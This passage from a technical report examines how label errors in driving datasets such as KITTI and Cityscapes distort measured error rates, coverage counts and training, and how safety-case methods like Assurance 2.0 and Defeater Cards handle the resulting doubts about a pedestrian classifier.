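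Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of the detectors as largely stable. This is true on COCO and Pascal VOC, where only close competitors change places, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO moves from well behind the detectors trained on that dataset to well ahead of them.

### Automatic error finders

Developers might use software to look for objects that people miss. Penquitt and colleagues tested three specialised methods that compare a detector's output with the existing labels and flag likely errors. They also tested a simpler method, which takes the detector's boxes that match no existing label and ranks them by confidence. The table compares this simple ranking with whichever specialised method best balanced the share of flags that were correct against the share of errors found.

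| Data set | Simple ranking: correct flags | Simple ranking: errors found | Best specialised method: correct flags | Best specialised method: errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 28% | 44% | 24% | 39% |
| COCO | 38% | 51% | 30% | 33% |
| Pascal VOC | 37% | 54% | 43% | 31% |
| KITTI | 57% | 62% | 41% | 34% |

The simple ranking had the better balance on all four data sets. Even so, on Cityscapes it missed more than half of the errors, and nearly three quarters of its flags were false. These results are optimistic, because the researchers set each method's cut-off to the value that worked best on errors they already knew about. A developer would have to choose a cut-off without knowing the errors.

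Such methods had looked much better in earlier tests, but those tests mostly used artificial errors, such as labels that researchers had deleted or altered at random. In real datasets, labellers tend to miss objects that are hard to see, and a detector may miss them for the same reason.

### Small, distant and partly hidden people

An earlier study by many of the same researchers, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), focused on pedestrians. It checked 1,497 KITTI images that originally had 896 labelled pedestrians. Eleven annotators judged whether each box contained a real human, and 11 judged what the person was doing, with extra votes where they disagreed. Asking the two questions separately helps distinguish people from posters and statues, and pedestrians from cyclists.

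The results again depend on which people the researchers count. The last column below shows the errors divided by the sum of the errors and the original labels.

| Pedestrians included | Missing | Misplaced | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size, whole picture, 50% agreement | 683 | 179 | 49.0% |
| At least 25 pixels high, outside "don't care" regions, 50% agreement | 228 | 156 | 30.0% |
| At least 25 pixels high, outside "don't care" regions, 80% agreement | 97 | 109 | 18.7% |
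| At least 40 pixels high, outside "don't care" regions, 80% agreement | 42 | 87 | 12.6% |

The researchers report that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Their counts give a lower figure, 12.6%, for the tallest and clearest pedestrians, and most of the errors in that group are misplaced boxes. Even that rate is too high for a developer to treat the labels as exact.

Height in pixels is mostly a matter of distance:

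height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance.

With a focal length of 720 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 40 pixels high at about 31 metres and 25 pixels high at about 49 metres. A count that starts at 40 pixels leaves out everyone farther away than about 31 metres, and a car at motorway speed needs much more distance than that to stop. The strict counts are better evidence of clear-cut mistakes, but they exclude many people a fast vehicle needs to detect early.

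In the 2026 study, the number of objects missing from the KITTI training labels falls from 17,371 to 3,579 when only objects at least 25 pixels tall are counted, and to 944 when the minimum is 40 pixels. Penquitt and colleagues also describe many of the missing objects in the four datasets as partly hidden or tightly packed, but give no separate counts for these. A person who is small in the picture or half hidden behind a parked car is hard for a detector to find and is also more likely to be missing from the labels used to test it.

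This pattern varies between data sets. The new labels added 65% more pedestrians to the KITTI training pictures, but only 4% more people to the Cityscapes validation pictures. The number of labelled bicycles in those Cityscapes pictures rose by 59%, partly because of the group labels. A developer should therefore be wary of applying an error rate from one road data set to another, or from cars to cyclists within the same one.

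Correcting labels can introduce new errors. In the KITTI pedestrian study, the cheapest review method, which used a single question about whether each box showed a pedestrian, introduced several hundred. Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality review added more mistakes than it removed.

### Benchmarks made by experts

Benchmarks written by experts also contain errors. Audits in 2026 found faults in SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The label in such benchmarks is a reference answer or a program that checks answers, so a faulty label can cause a correct solution to fail.

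### Labels inside the car industry

The data behind commercial driving systems are mostly private, and the best available evidence about them comes from interviews. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. The companies included a carmaker, several kinds of supplier and a specialist annotation firm.

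The researchers sorted the problems into 18 types, grouped under completeness, accuracy and consistency. Some are label errors in the sense used here, such as wrong classes and misplaced boxes. Others are causes of error, such as unclear instructions and a lack of feedback to annotators.

Many causes of label errors come from the way companies divide the work. A carmaker's requirements may pass through several suppliers and lose detail before they reach the annotators. One participant said that annotators should not have to read 140 pages of guidelines, while another described guidelines that never defined which pedestrians were "relevant". A third recalled a list of classes from the United States that had no entry for trams.

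Labeling software can also introduce errors. Companies often have a program propose labels for people to check, and one participant said that annotators trusted the proposals too readily. If several annotators accept the same wrong proposal, they will agree with one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right.

The study's closest category to wrong condition tags is "attribute omission", where details such as an object's colour, state or degree of occlusion are missing. Saeeda and colleagues do not measure how often this or any other error occurs. They also dropped problems that came up three times or fewer, so their list might not include a rare but dangerous kind of error.

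Error rates in private driving data could be higher or lower than in public benchmarks. A company can use video and laser measurements to find people who are hard to see in a single picture, and can pay for several rounds of review. But it has far more data to label, and one participant said that checking it all by hand was not economically viable. Another recalled annotation companies that aimed for 95% accuracy, but this was not a measured result. Northcutt and colleagues expect many private data sets to have more errors than the well-known benchmarks, but they did not test any. A developer who needs an error rate for a private data set will have to measure it, preferably with separate results for small and partly hidden people and for each listed condition.

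## What wrong labels do to a measured error rate

Testers measure a model's error rate by counting how often its outputs differ from the recorded labels. When a label is wrong, a correct output counts as an error, and a wrong output counts as correct if it matches the label. Label errors can therefore make a model look much worse or much better than it is, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the labellers.

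### When the mistakes are unrelated

Let e be the true error rate of a classifier with two classes, such as "pedestrian" and "other", and let r be the share of wrong labels in the test set. Assume that the classifier is equally likely to be wrong whether the label is right or wrong. The output differs from the label when exactly one of them is wrong, so

measured error = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r.

For a true error rate e of 0.1% and a label error rate r of 3%, the measured error rate is 0.097% + 2.997%, or 3.09%. This is about 31 times the true rate. A perfect classifier would have a measured error rate of 3.00% on the same test, so the test barely distinguishes the two classifiers.

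Labels can be wrong more often than the model they are used to evaluate. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that labels from users or outside adjudicators had higher error rates than the best email spam filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source.

Developers who know r can rearrange the formula to recover the true error:

e = (measured error − r) ÷ (1 − 2r).

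*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three medical methods of this kind. They also require that the reference's error rate is known and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the test being evaluated. The developers of a very good model have to know r almost exactly. If the measured error is 3.09% and they believe that r is 2.9% instead of 3%, they calculate a true error of 0.2%, twice the real figure. If they believe that r is 3.1%, they calculate a negative error rate.

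A larger test set can make up for some label errors. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculate how many imperfectly labelled examples are worth one perfectly labelled example, and find that the number can be surprisingly low. With a known label error rate of 3%, comparing the variances of the error estimates from imperfect and perfect labels gives about 1.4 when the classifier's true error rate is 10%, but about 34 when it is 0.1%.

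### Rare classes

The label error rate in a rare class can be much higher than the average. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that was right on 80% of positive and 80% of negative cases, and tested it against labels with 2%, 10% or 18% errors. When a tenth of the cases were positive and 10% of the labels were wrong at random, measured accuracy on negative cases was 79%, close to the true 80%. But half of the cases labelled positive were really negative, so measured accuracy on positive cases works out at only 50%.

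Each open-road cell in the pedestrian data has 200 pedestrian crops and 1,800 others. If labellers mislabel 3% of each class, they label 194 pedestrian crops correctly and 54 other crops as pedestrians. About 22% of the crops labelled "pedestrian" then show something else, so a perfect classifier would appear to miss about 22% of the pedestrians.

### When the model repeats the labellers' mistakes

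Mistakes are often related. A person in dark clothes at night is hard for both a labeller and a classifier to see, and a classifier trained on labels from the same team can learn that team's habits. Let a be the classifier's error rate on correctly labelled crops, and s the share of wrong labels that it repeats. With two classes,

measured error = (1 − r)a + r(1 − s)

true error = (1 − r)a + rs.

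The table uses a = 0.1% and r = 3%.

| Wrong labels that the model repeats | Measured error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (unrelated mistakes) | 3.09% | 0.10% |
| 20% | 2.50% | 0.70% |
| 50% | 1.60% | 1.60% |
| 80% | 0.70% | 2.50% |
| 100% | 0.10% | 3.10% |

If 3% of a test set's labels are wrong, a classifier that repeats 80% of those wrong labels and has a measured error of 0.7% has a true error of 2.5%. The true error is higher than the measured error by r(2s − 1), where r is the fraction of test labels that are wrong and s is the fraction of those wrong labels that the classifier repeats. The test therefore understates the error of any classifier that repeats more than half of the wrong labels.

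Foody describes an extreme case in which a classifier no better than a coin toss is tested against labels of which 30% are wrong, and all the wrong labels fall on cases the classifier also gets wrong. The classifier's outputs would match the labels 80% of the time.

Lam and Stork also derive bounds on the true error when the mistakes are related. Simpler bounds for two classes follow from counting. The true error is at least the difference between the label error rate r and the measured error, and at most their sum. If r is 3% and the measured error is 0.7%, the true error is between 2.3% and 3.7%. A measured error well below r is therefore a warning, because the model can achieve it only by repeating wrong labels.

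It is hard to say how large s usually is, and it probably varies between models, since Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image networks reproduced the labellers' systematic mistakes more than smaller ones did. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) warns that models trained on wrong labels can look substantially more accurate than they are if they are also tested on wrong labels. It also argues for controlling different types of error separately. For a pedestrian classifier, s could be low for rubbish bins labelled "pedestrian" but high for half-hidden people labelled "other", and the second type of error matters more for safety.

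### Objects that nobody labelled

For an object detector, the main safety measure is usually recall, the share of real objects that it finds. Let m be the share of real objects with no label, R₁ the detector's recall on labelled objects, and R₂ its recall on unlabelled ones. Then

true recall = (1 − m)R₁ + mR₂.

An ordinary test measures only R₁, the recall on labelled objects. The original Cityscapes labels missed 11.1% of visible objects. If a detector finds 95% of the labelled objects and 50% of the unlabelled ones, its true recall is 0.889 × 95% + 0.111 × 50% = 90.0%. It therefore misses 10% of visible objects, twice the 5% measured by the test.

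The 50% is an assumption. True recall would be 86.7% if R₂ were 20%, and 95% if unlabelled objects were as easy to find as labelled ones, though they are probably harder. Penquitt and colleagues noticed that their detectors rarely predicted small pedestrians in KITTI, and they attribute this to the training labels containing few small objects.

Missing labels also inflate the false-alarm count. Out of 1,000 real objects, this detector finds about 845 of the 889 labelled ones and 55 of the 111 unlabelled ones. The test counts those 55 as false alarms. Developers who raise the detector's confidence threshold to reduce false alarms may make it miss more people. To estimate R₂, they would have to search a random sample of pictures for unlabelled objects and check how many of those objects the detector found.

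### Wrong tags and the coverage count

Label errors can make a cell with too few examples pass the coverage check. For example, suppose the minimum is 100 pedestrian crops, and a cell has 60 pedestrian crops and 1,940 others. If labellers swap 3% of the labels in each class, about 116 crops are labelled as pedestrians and the cell passes, but only 58 of those crops show pedestrians.

Wrong condition tags have a similar effect. The pedestrian data have 200 pedestrian crops tagged night, fog and open road. If fewer than half of these crops have all three tags right, the cell holds fewer than 100 confirmed examples and coverage falls from 18 of 18 cells to 17. If each tag is right 79% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right for about 49% of the crops, or 99 out of 200. Other crops that belong in the cell may be tagged wrongly, but finding them would mean checking the rest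 of the collection.

Wrong tags can also hide poor performance. Suppose half of the crops tagged as foggy really show clear weather, and the classifier's error rate is 20% in fog and 1% in clear weather. The measured error rate for "fog" is then 10.5%.

There is little direct evidence on how wrong condition tags affect driving models. The closest comes from *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026). It tests a method that compresses a training set into a few artificial examples while trying to treat demographic or other groups equally. Replacing half of the group tags with wrong ones raised a measure of the gap between groups from 13.0% to 17.9% on digits with coloured backgrounds. In two other tests, the gap rose from 20.2% to 37.0% and from 15.7% to 38.5%. Accuracy on the coloured digits stayed close to 94%, so someone checking only average accuracy would have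 missed the change.

### Label errors in the training data

Training can work despite a fair number of random label errors. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) gives conditions under which a classifier trained on imperfect labels still approaches the best possible one as the amount of data grows. For example, if labellers swap the two classes at the same rate for every input, the more likely class usually remains the more likely label.

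But a safety-related classifier may need to act on a small chance that a crop shows a person. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* shows how label errors interfere with this. If labellers swap a share δ of each class, the odds that a model learns are

apparent odds = (true odds + ε) ÷ (ε × true odds + 1), where ε = δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Suppose the developers want the model to output "pedestrian" whenever the odds are above 1 to 100. With δ = 3%, the apparent odds never fall below 0.031, even for an empty road, so a model that had learned the recorded labels perfectly would call every crop a pedestrian. The developers would need to raise the threshold to about 0.041, which they can calculate only if they know δ.

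Label errors do more damage in small groups. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly swapped training labels in Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy on the test images. They compared group DRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss; KNN-RAD, which is designed for data with label errors; and their own method, POTER.

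| Wrong training labels added | Group DRO | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

Label errors can weaken both the test and group DRO, one of the standard remedies for shortcuts. Jo and colleagues explain that a high loss may come from a useful exception, such as a waterbird on land, or from a mislabelled picture.

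When all the added errors were in the two rare groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5% as the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%. KNN-RAD corrects each label using the labels of similar examples, which fails when most of those labels are also wrong. The two groups contain only 240 of the 4,795 training images, so wrong labels on 60% of them are just 3% of all the labels. A developer who knew only the overall rate could not distinguish this case from one where the wrong labels were spread evenly across the training set.

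POTER still reached 78.3% at the highest setting. It compares each training picture with correctly labelled examples of the rare groups and gives less weight to pictures that do not resemble the examples with the same label. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" gets little weight because it does not resemble the reference waterbirds. The method therefore depends on a trustworthy reference set that includes the rare groups.

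*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports similar resilience for another method that uses a carefully labelled reference set. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels outside that set were corrupted. The method gave almost no weight to mislabelled examples from rare groups, effectively deleting them. A cell that passed the coverage check with 100 examples may therefore contribute far fewer to training.

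The harm also depends on how easily a model can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment in which disease classifiers were trained with 25% of the positive cases in one patient group marked as negative, then tested on correct labels. The models mostly recovered when the groups were hard to tell apart, because they applied what they had learned from the other group, but accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group when the groups were easy to distinguish. Night pictures are easy to tell from day pictures, so errors in night labels may well make a model worse specifically at night.

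Filling a gap with badly labelled data can be worse than leaving it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that when labels were fairly weakly biased against a disadvantaged group, leaving that group out of the training set sometimes gave its members better results than including it. These experiments concern people and systematic bias, so they are only indirect evidence about fog, but they are a reason to check the labels before adding hundreds of examples to complete a coverage table.

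### Checking a random sample

Developers can respond to doubts about labels with an audit, in which reviewers relabel a sample of the data. They should choose the sample at random, because checking only the cases where the model and the label disagree finds many errors but misses every wrong label that the model also predicts.

A test set of 10,000 crops might have 300 wrong labels, of which the classifier repeats 240. The classifier also makes 10 errors on correctly labelled crops. Its output therefore disagrees with the label on 70 crops, and reviewers who check only those 70 correct 60 labels. Measured error falls from 0.7% to 0.1%, while the true error is still 2.5%. Medical researchers call a related problem partial verification bias. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, when doctors are more likely to verify positive test results than negative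 ones, studies that leave out the unverified patients overestimate the share of cases the test finds.

The reviewers should not see the original label, the model's output or one another's answers. When they disagree, an adjudicator decides, ideally with more evidence, such as the video frames before and after the picture. The adjudicator should also examine some cases where all the reviewers agree.

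The number of errors in the sample gives an upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact binomial bound with 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

If reviewers find no errors in 300 checks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors. If reviewers find k errors, the bound is the error rate at which the chance of finding k or fewer is 5%.

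| Labels checked | No errors found | 1 error found | 3 errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

Penquitt and colleagues audited their own corrected KITTI labels this way. In 200 random pictures, experts found that the labels had arguably missed two of 379 pedestrians. That is a rate of 0.5%, with an upper bound of about 1.7%. The bound is a little optimistic because the formula assumes independent checks, and missed people can cluster in the same picture.

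The same formula applies to a model that passes a test without failures. A classifier with no errors on 3,000 random crops has an error rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided the labels are right and the crops represent the conditions of use. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, notes that a lower target failure rate requires a more exact estimate. He also warns that machine learning failures are not spread evenly over inputs, so a sample that under-represents difficult conditions will give too low a rate. If 3% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect classifier would disagree with about 90 of the 3,000 labels, and reviewers would have to determine the correct labels for those crops before anyone could use the bound.

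### A bound for every class and cell

An overall bound of 0.1% on wrong labels would allow 36 errors among the 36,000 crops in the example, and all 36 could be among the 200 pedestrian crops of a single open-road cell. A developer might therefore want a separate 0.1% bound for each class in each cell. There are 36 such groups, 18 with 200 crops and 18 with 1,800. The binomial formula requires about 3,000 checks without an error in each group, more than any group contains.

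That formula treats the crops as a sample from an endless supply. A claim about only these crops needs fewer checks, but it still requires checking most of them. A single wrong label in a group of 200 is an error rate of 0.5%, so the claim requires every label to be right. To have a 95% chance of finding one wrong label, a random sample must include 190 of the 200 crops. In a group of 1,800, the claim allows one error but not two, and ruling out two takes about 1,400 checks. Across all the groups, that adds up to nearly 29,000 of the 36,000 crops, so the developers might as well check them all.

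A complete re-check is affordable at this scale. In the KITTI study, annotators gave an average of 33 answers per box, which took 78 seconds of work per box in total. At that rate, 36,000 crops would take about 780 hours and cost about €3,500 at the annotators' wage of €4.50 an hour. Checking the three condition tags would add to this, and a re-check would cost far more for a company with tens of millions of labelled objects.

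Even re-checking every label supports a claim only about the crops in the collection. If the developers want to claim that their labelling process will be equally accurate on new foggy night crops, 200 correct labels cannot put the upper bound on its error rate below 1.5%.

### Reviewers who share the annotators' mistakes

Checking every label removes the uncertainty from sampling but leaves the reviewers' errors. If 3% of the labels are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of them, 0.3% remain wrong, three times the 0.1% target. A second review with the same success rate would reduce this to 0.03% if its misses were unrelated to the first review's, but would leave it at 0.3% if both teams missed the same cases. Reviewers can also change correct labels by mistake.

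A majority vote among several people can be much more accurate than one person's label when their mistakes are independent. If each person is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 0.7% of the time and a majority of five about 0.1%. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) shows that several mediocre labellers can provide at least as much information as one expert. But if everyone mislabels the same 1% of the crops, adding more votes can't bring the error rate below 1%.

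Experts can agree closely and still give wrong labels. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* presents a correction for medical tests in which experts interpret both the new test and the reference. The correction uses kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. It helps when experts are inconsistent, but experts who all misread a picture in the same way produce a high kappa and therefore little correction.

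Developers can estimate how many label errors reviewers miss by planting some. They change the labels on a few hundred crops whose content they know, mix these with the other crops, and count how many of the changed labels the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 80%, finding no errors in 300 ordinary checks puts an upper bound of about 1.2% on the label error rate, instead of 1.0%. Planted errors, like planted shortcuts, may be easier to catch than real ones, so the developers should include difficult cases such as distant and partly hidden people.

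Reviewers who look at the same image are also limited by what it shows. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review of dental research, separates three questions about a reference: whether people determined it without using the image under test, how accurate it is, and whether it measures what the claim is about. An expert's reading of an X-ray is a suitable reference for a claim about what is visible on that X-ray, but not for a claim that a patient has the disease.

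Reviewers who see only a pedestrian detector's camera images can tell whether a person is visible in them. But a safety claim concerns whether a person was on the road, including anyone hidden from the camera by fog. Checking that requires another source, such as laser measurements, later video frames as the car gets closer, or a staged scene in which the testers know where everyone stood.

### Cases with no agreed answer

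Even careful reviewers with plenty of time will disagree about some pictures. Penquitt and colleagues asked three experts to sort 200 boxes into "clearly" a pedestrian, "maybe" and "no". For the boxes the experts called "maybe", the annotators' votes gave an average probability of 0.48 that the box contained a pedestrian. The split votes therefore reflected real ambiguity, and forcing them into a yes or no would have created labels with a roughly even chance of being wrong.

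How developers treat ambiguous crops can affect the measured error rate more than the classifier's mistakes on clear ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 foggy night crops are ambiguous, and the classifier is wrong on 10 of the other 950. Leaving out the ambiguous crops gives an error rate of 1.1%, while counting them all as errors gives 6.0%. Reporting both figures, with the number of ambiguous crops, lets readers see how much the error rate depends on this choice.

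Annotators sometimes disagree because the requirement is unclear. Burton notes that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague until someone specifies what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, and how much of the person may be hidden. In the KITTI study, some annotators drew boxes around only the visible part of a person, and others around the whole estimated body. Both choices are defensible, and collecting more annotators' votes would not determine which one the vehicle needs.

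The developers could require the vehicle to slow down for an ambiguous shape on the road as it would for a person. Testers can then check whether the vehicle slowed down without having to establish what the shape was, though the requirement will cause some unnecessary braking.

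## Answering the defeaters in a safety case

An engineer who finds a defeater can refute it with evidence, change the argument or the system so that it no longer applies, or accept it as residual doubt. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how this works in Assurance 2.0, a strict method for building safety cases. If investigation shows that a defeater is true, the developers must revise the argument, and perhaps the system, unless they judge the flaw insignificant and accept it. They might, for example, add a monitor that detects a hazardous condition while the system runs. If the defeater is a false alarm, they keep it in the case as a comment, along with the evidence against it, so that later reviewers with the same worry can find the answer.

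Evidence can refute a defeater only if it would probably have looked different had the defeater been true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, suggest several ways to measure this, including one from wartime codebreaking:

weight of evidence = log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)],

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. Let C be "the pedestrian classifier does not rely on crossing stripes", and let E be the fact that all 18 cells are full. The developers count the crops before they train anything, so E is equally likely whether C is true or false. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which means that full coverage gives C no support at all.

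An intervention test is much more informative. The classifier in the running example finds 99% of pedestrians at crossings and 70% on the open road. If stripes explain the whole difference, painting them out of the crossing pictures should change about 29% of its answers. The chance of seeing no change in 100 such pictures would then be less than one in a hundred trillion.

### Closing a case or counting doubts

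In Assurance 2.0, each claim is true, false or unsupported. A true or uninvestigated defeater makes the claim it affects, and every claim above it, unsupported. The affected claim does not become false, because most defeaters only call a claim into question. For instance, a classifier that relies on stripes might still be safe enough. The case stays open until the developers have refuted or explicitly accepted every defeater. They aim for what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, where no remaining doubt could change the decision.

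An older approach, eliminative argumentation, measures progress by the doubts that engineers have eliminated. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein write confidence as i|n ("i out of n"), where n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number eliminated. In their example, the claim is that a medical device's keypad markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review and a log with no user errors. They find six specific reasons for doubt, such as the possibility that the review covered an outdated design, and eliminate four, so confidence is 4|6. The two remaining doubts are whether the test users and the conditions of use were typical.

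The count i|n, meaning that i of n doubts have been eliminated, is easy to misread as a probability. Suppose the developers in the pedestrian example have three doubts, about stripes, unlisted cues and labels, and eliminate the first and third. Their confidence is 2|3. If they split the doubt about labels into one for each cell, their confidence becomes 19|20, although they have learned nothing new. Goodenough and colleagues warn that i|n is not a fraction and care mainly about which doubts remain.

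An Assurance 2.0 case can include an eliminative argument, in which the developers attach the claim "the system is unsafe" and try to refute every way it could be true. Bloomfield and colleagues generally prefer positive arguments but see this as a useful guard against confirmation bias. It is hard to apply to shortcuts because the developers would need a complete list of the cues that could make the classifier unsafe.

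Bloomfield and Rushby also propose a numerical check: the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims that support it. If the doubts about stripes, unlisted cues and labels are 1%, 29% and 2%, confidence is at least 68%. Deleting the claim about unlisted cues would raise this minimum to 97%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this oddity, but reply that the shortened argument would no longer establish its conclusion. They therefore check the logic first and use the numbers only to compare arguments or decide where more work is needed.

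Both approaches let developers stop with some doubts unresolved. Assurance 2.0 has the stricter rule, which requires showing that each remaining doubt's likelihood combined with its worst consequence is below a threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt "significant" if it exceeds the threshold on its own, and developers may not accept such a doubt. A "minor" doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it, so developers must track the total.

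### Defeater Cards

A decision to accept a doubt is hard to review years later if nobody recorded the reasons. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted published defeaters into seven categories that can serve as a checklist for finding them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (June 2026), in *Defeater Cards*, then proposed a standard form, or card, for recording them. They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and arranged the card around six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. Each card also has a version, a date and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

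One of their filled-in cards concerns a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The safety argument rested on the assumption that using several sensors would make detection more reliable. According to the card, combining readings from badly calibrated sensors amplified their shared errors, and the problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. The recorded remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which may help with glare but would not correct the calibration. A reviewer can notice this mismatch because the cause and the remedy are on the same page, which is a good argument for the cards. The example also shows that a card can be fully filled in and still leave part of the problem unsolved.

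Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the form on two systems but have not yet tested it with users. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers fill a case with easily answered doubts and leave out the serious ones.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Few complete safety cases for learned components are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that works only in a driving simulator. The safety case follows the York method of Hawkins and colleagues. The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

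Borg and colleagues list 20 data requirements under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Three concern labels: each box must contain the whole pedestrian, it must be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension, and every pedestrian must have a correct label. As evidence, they point out that the simulator produces the labels, and they also checked a sample by hand. This is reasonable for a simulator, which has the position of each person it draws, but it does not apply to human labels on real pictures. Even in the simulated data, one box was far too large to be useful, probably because a single visible pixel of the pedestrian lay well below the arm.

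None of the 20 requirements covers which cues predict the label. The closest one requires both positive and negative examples. The model's behaviour suggests why requiring more would be useful. Almost every object in the simulated development data was a pedestrian, and the model could not distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes until the team added pictures of cylinders. In later tests it still misclassified some cones and spheres as pedestrians. A rule such as "anything that stands out from the empty road is a pedestrian" would explain these errors, but the shapes being unfamiliar would also explain them. The team addressed the remaining errors by adding a monitor that rejects unfamiliar objects.

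The system tests covered 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK braked as early as its design allowed in all 25, but two still ended in a collision. If the scenarios were a random sample, 25 successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 11% of cases.

### The classifier relies on crossing markings

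The pedestrian classifier misses 30% of pedestrians on the open road. The defeater is true, so the developers have to change the classifier. Suppose they collect many more examples of pedestrians on the open road, balance the classes within each cell, and train a second version.

They then take 3,000 pictures of different pedestrians at crossings, paint out the stripes, and find that the classifier's answer never changes. If the pairs of original and edited pictures are independent, the edit changes the answer in at most about 0.1% of such pictures, with 95% confidence.

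The bound depends heavily on what the developers edited, because crossings also have traffic lights, lowered kerbs and textured paving, and the classifier might use any of these. The pictures also have to show different people. If 100 people supplied 30 frames each, and all the frames of one person gave the same result, the test would provide only as much evidence as about 100 pairs, and the bound would be about 3%.

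Real pictures from the open road avoid the first problem because they lack everything that usually accompanies a crossing. Suppose the new classifier misses 54 of 9,000 pedestrians there and 45 of 9,000 at crossings. The miss rates are then 0.6% and 0.5%, and the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.3 percentage points. This would be an unusually successful repair, since the better methods on Waterbirds still misclassified nearly a tenth of the worst group.

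The developers can now treat the doubt about stripes as refuted for this version of the classifier. A small doubt about the rest of the crossing remains, and the measured difference limits its size.

### The classifier relies on a cue nobody listed

No edit can test a cue nobody has thought of, so the evidence has to come from a search. If testers who detect 60% of planted shortcuts find nothing, the chance of a hidden shortcut falls from 50% to about 29%, as calculated earlier. If real shortcuts are harder to find than planted ones, it falls only to 39%.

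Bloomfield and Rushby measure how strongly evidence supports a claim by dividing the claim's probability after the evidence by its probability before, then taking the logarithm. In one of their examples the result is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". Here the evidence has raised the probability that there is no hidden shortcut from 50% to 71%, which gives 0.15.

Good results in every cell would help, but they could still hide a weakness in a small group. Suppose 1% of the pedestrians in a cell are pushing bicycles, and the classifier misses half of that group. That adds five misses per 1,000 pedestrians, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary errors.

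The developers have therefore reduced this defeater but not refuted it. Whether they may accept it depends on how the vehicle uses the classifier. If the classifier alone decides whether to brake, a 29% chance of a hidden weakness that could kill someone is surely significant, and they could not close the case under Assurance 2.0. If a driver is watching the road, or another sensor can trigger the brakes, the same doubt may be tolerable. A Defeater Card for this defeater could contain the following.

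| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Open, until the vehicle has another way to detect people |
| What | The classifier may use an unlisted cue that usually accompanies pedestrians |
| Why | Balancing the cells removes only links between the label and listed attributes |
| Who | Two testers outside the development team, with a 60% detection rate on planted cues |
| When | When the cue stops accompanying pedestrians, for example after a change of camera or region |
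| Where | Any cell, and especially small groups within a cell |
| How | Search again after each retraining, and review cases where the sensors disagree |
| Residual risk | Missed pedestrians in a group that nobody has identified |

### The labels are wrong in the sparsest cells

With 3% of the labels in each class wrong, more than a fifth of the crops labelled "pedestrian" in each open-road cell show something else. The developers therefore have reviewers check every crop.

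If the reviewers catch 90% of the errors, about five (2.6%) of the roughly 205 crops labelled "pedestrian" in each open-road cell would still be mislabelled. A second team that caught 90% of the remaining errors would leave about five mislabelled crops across all nine open-road cells.

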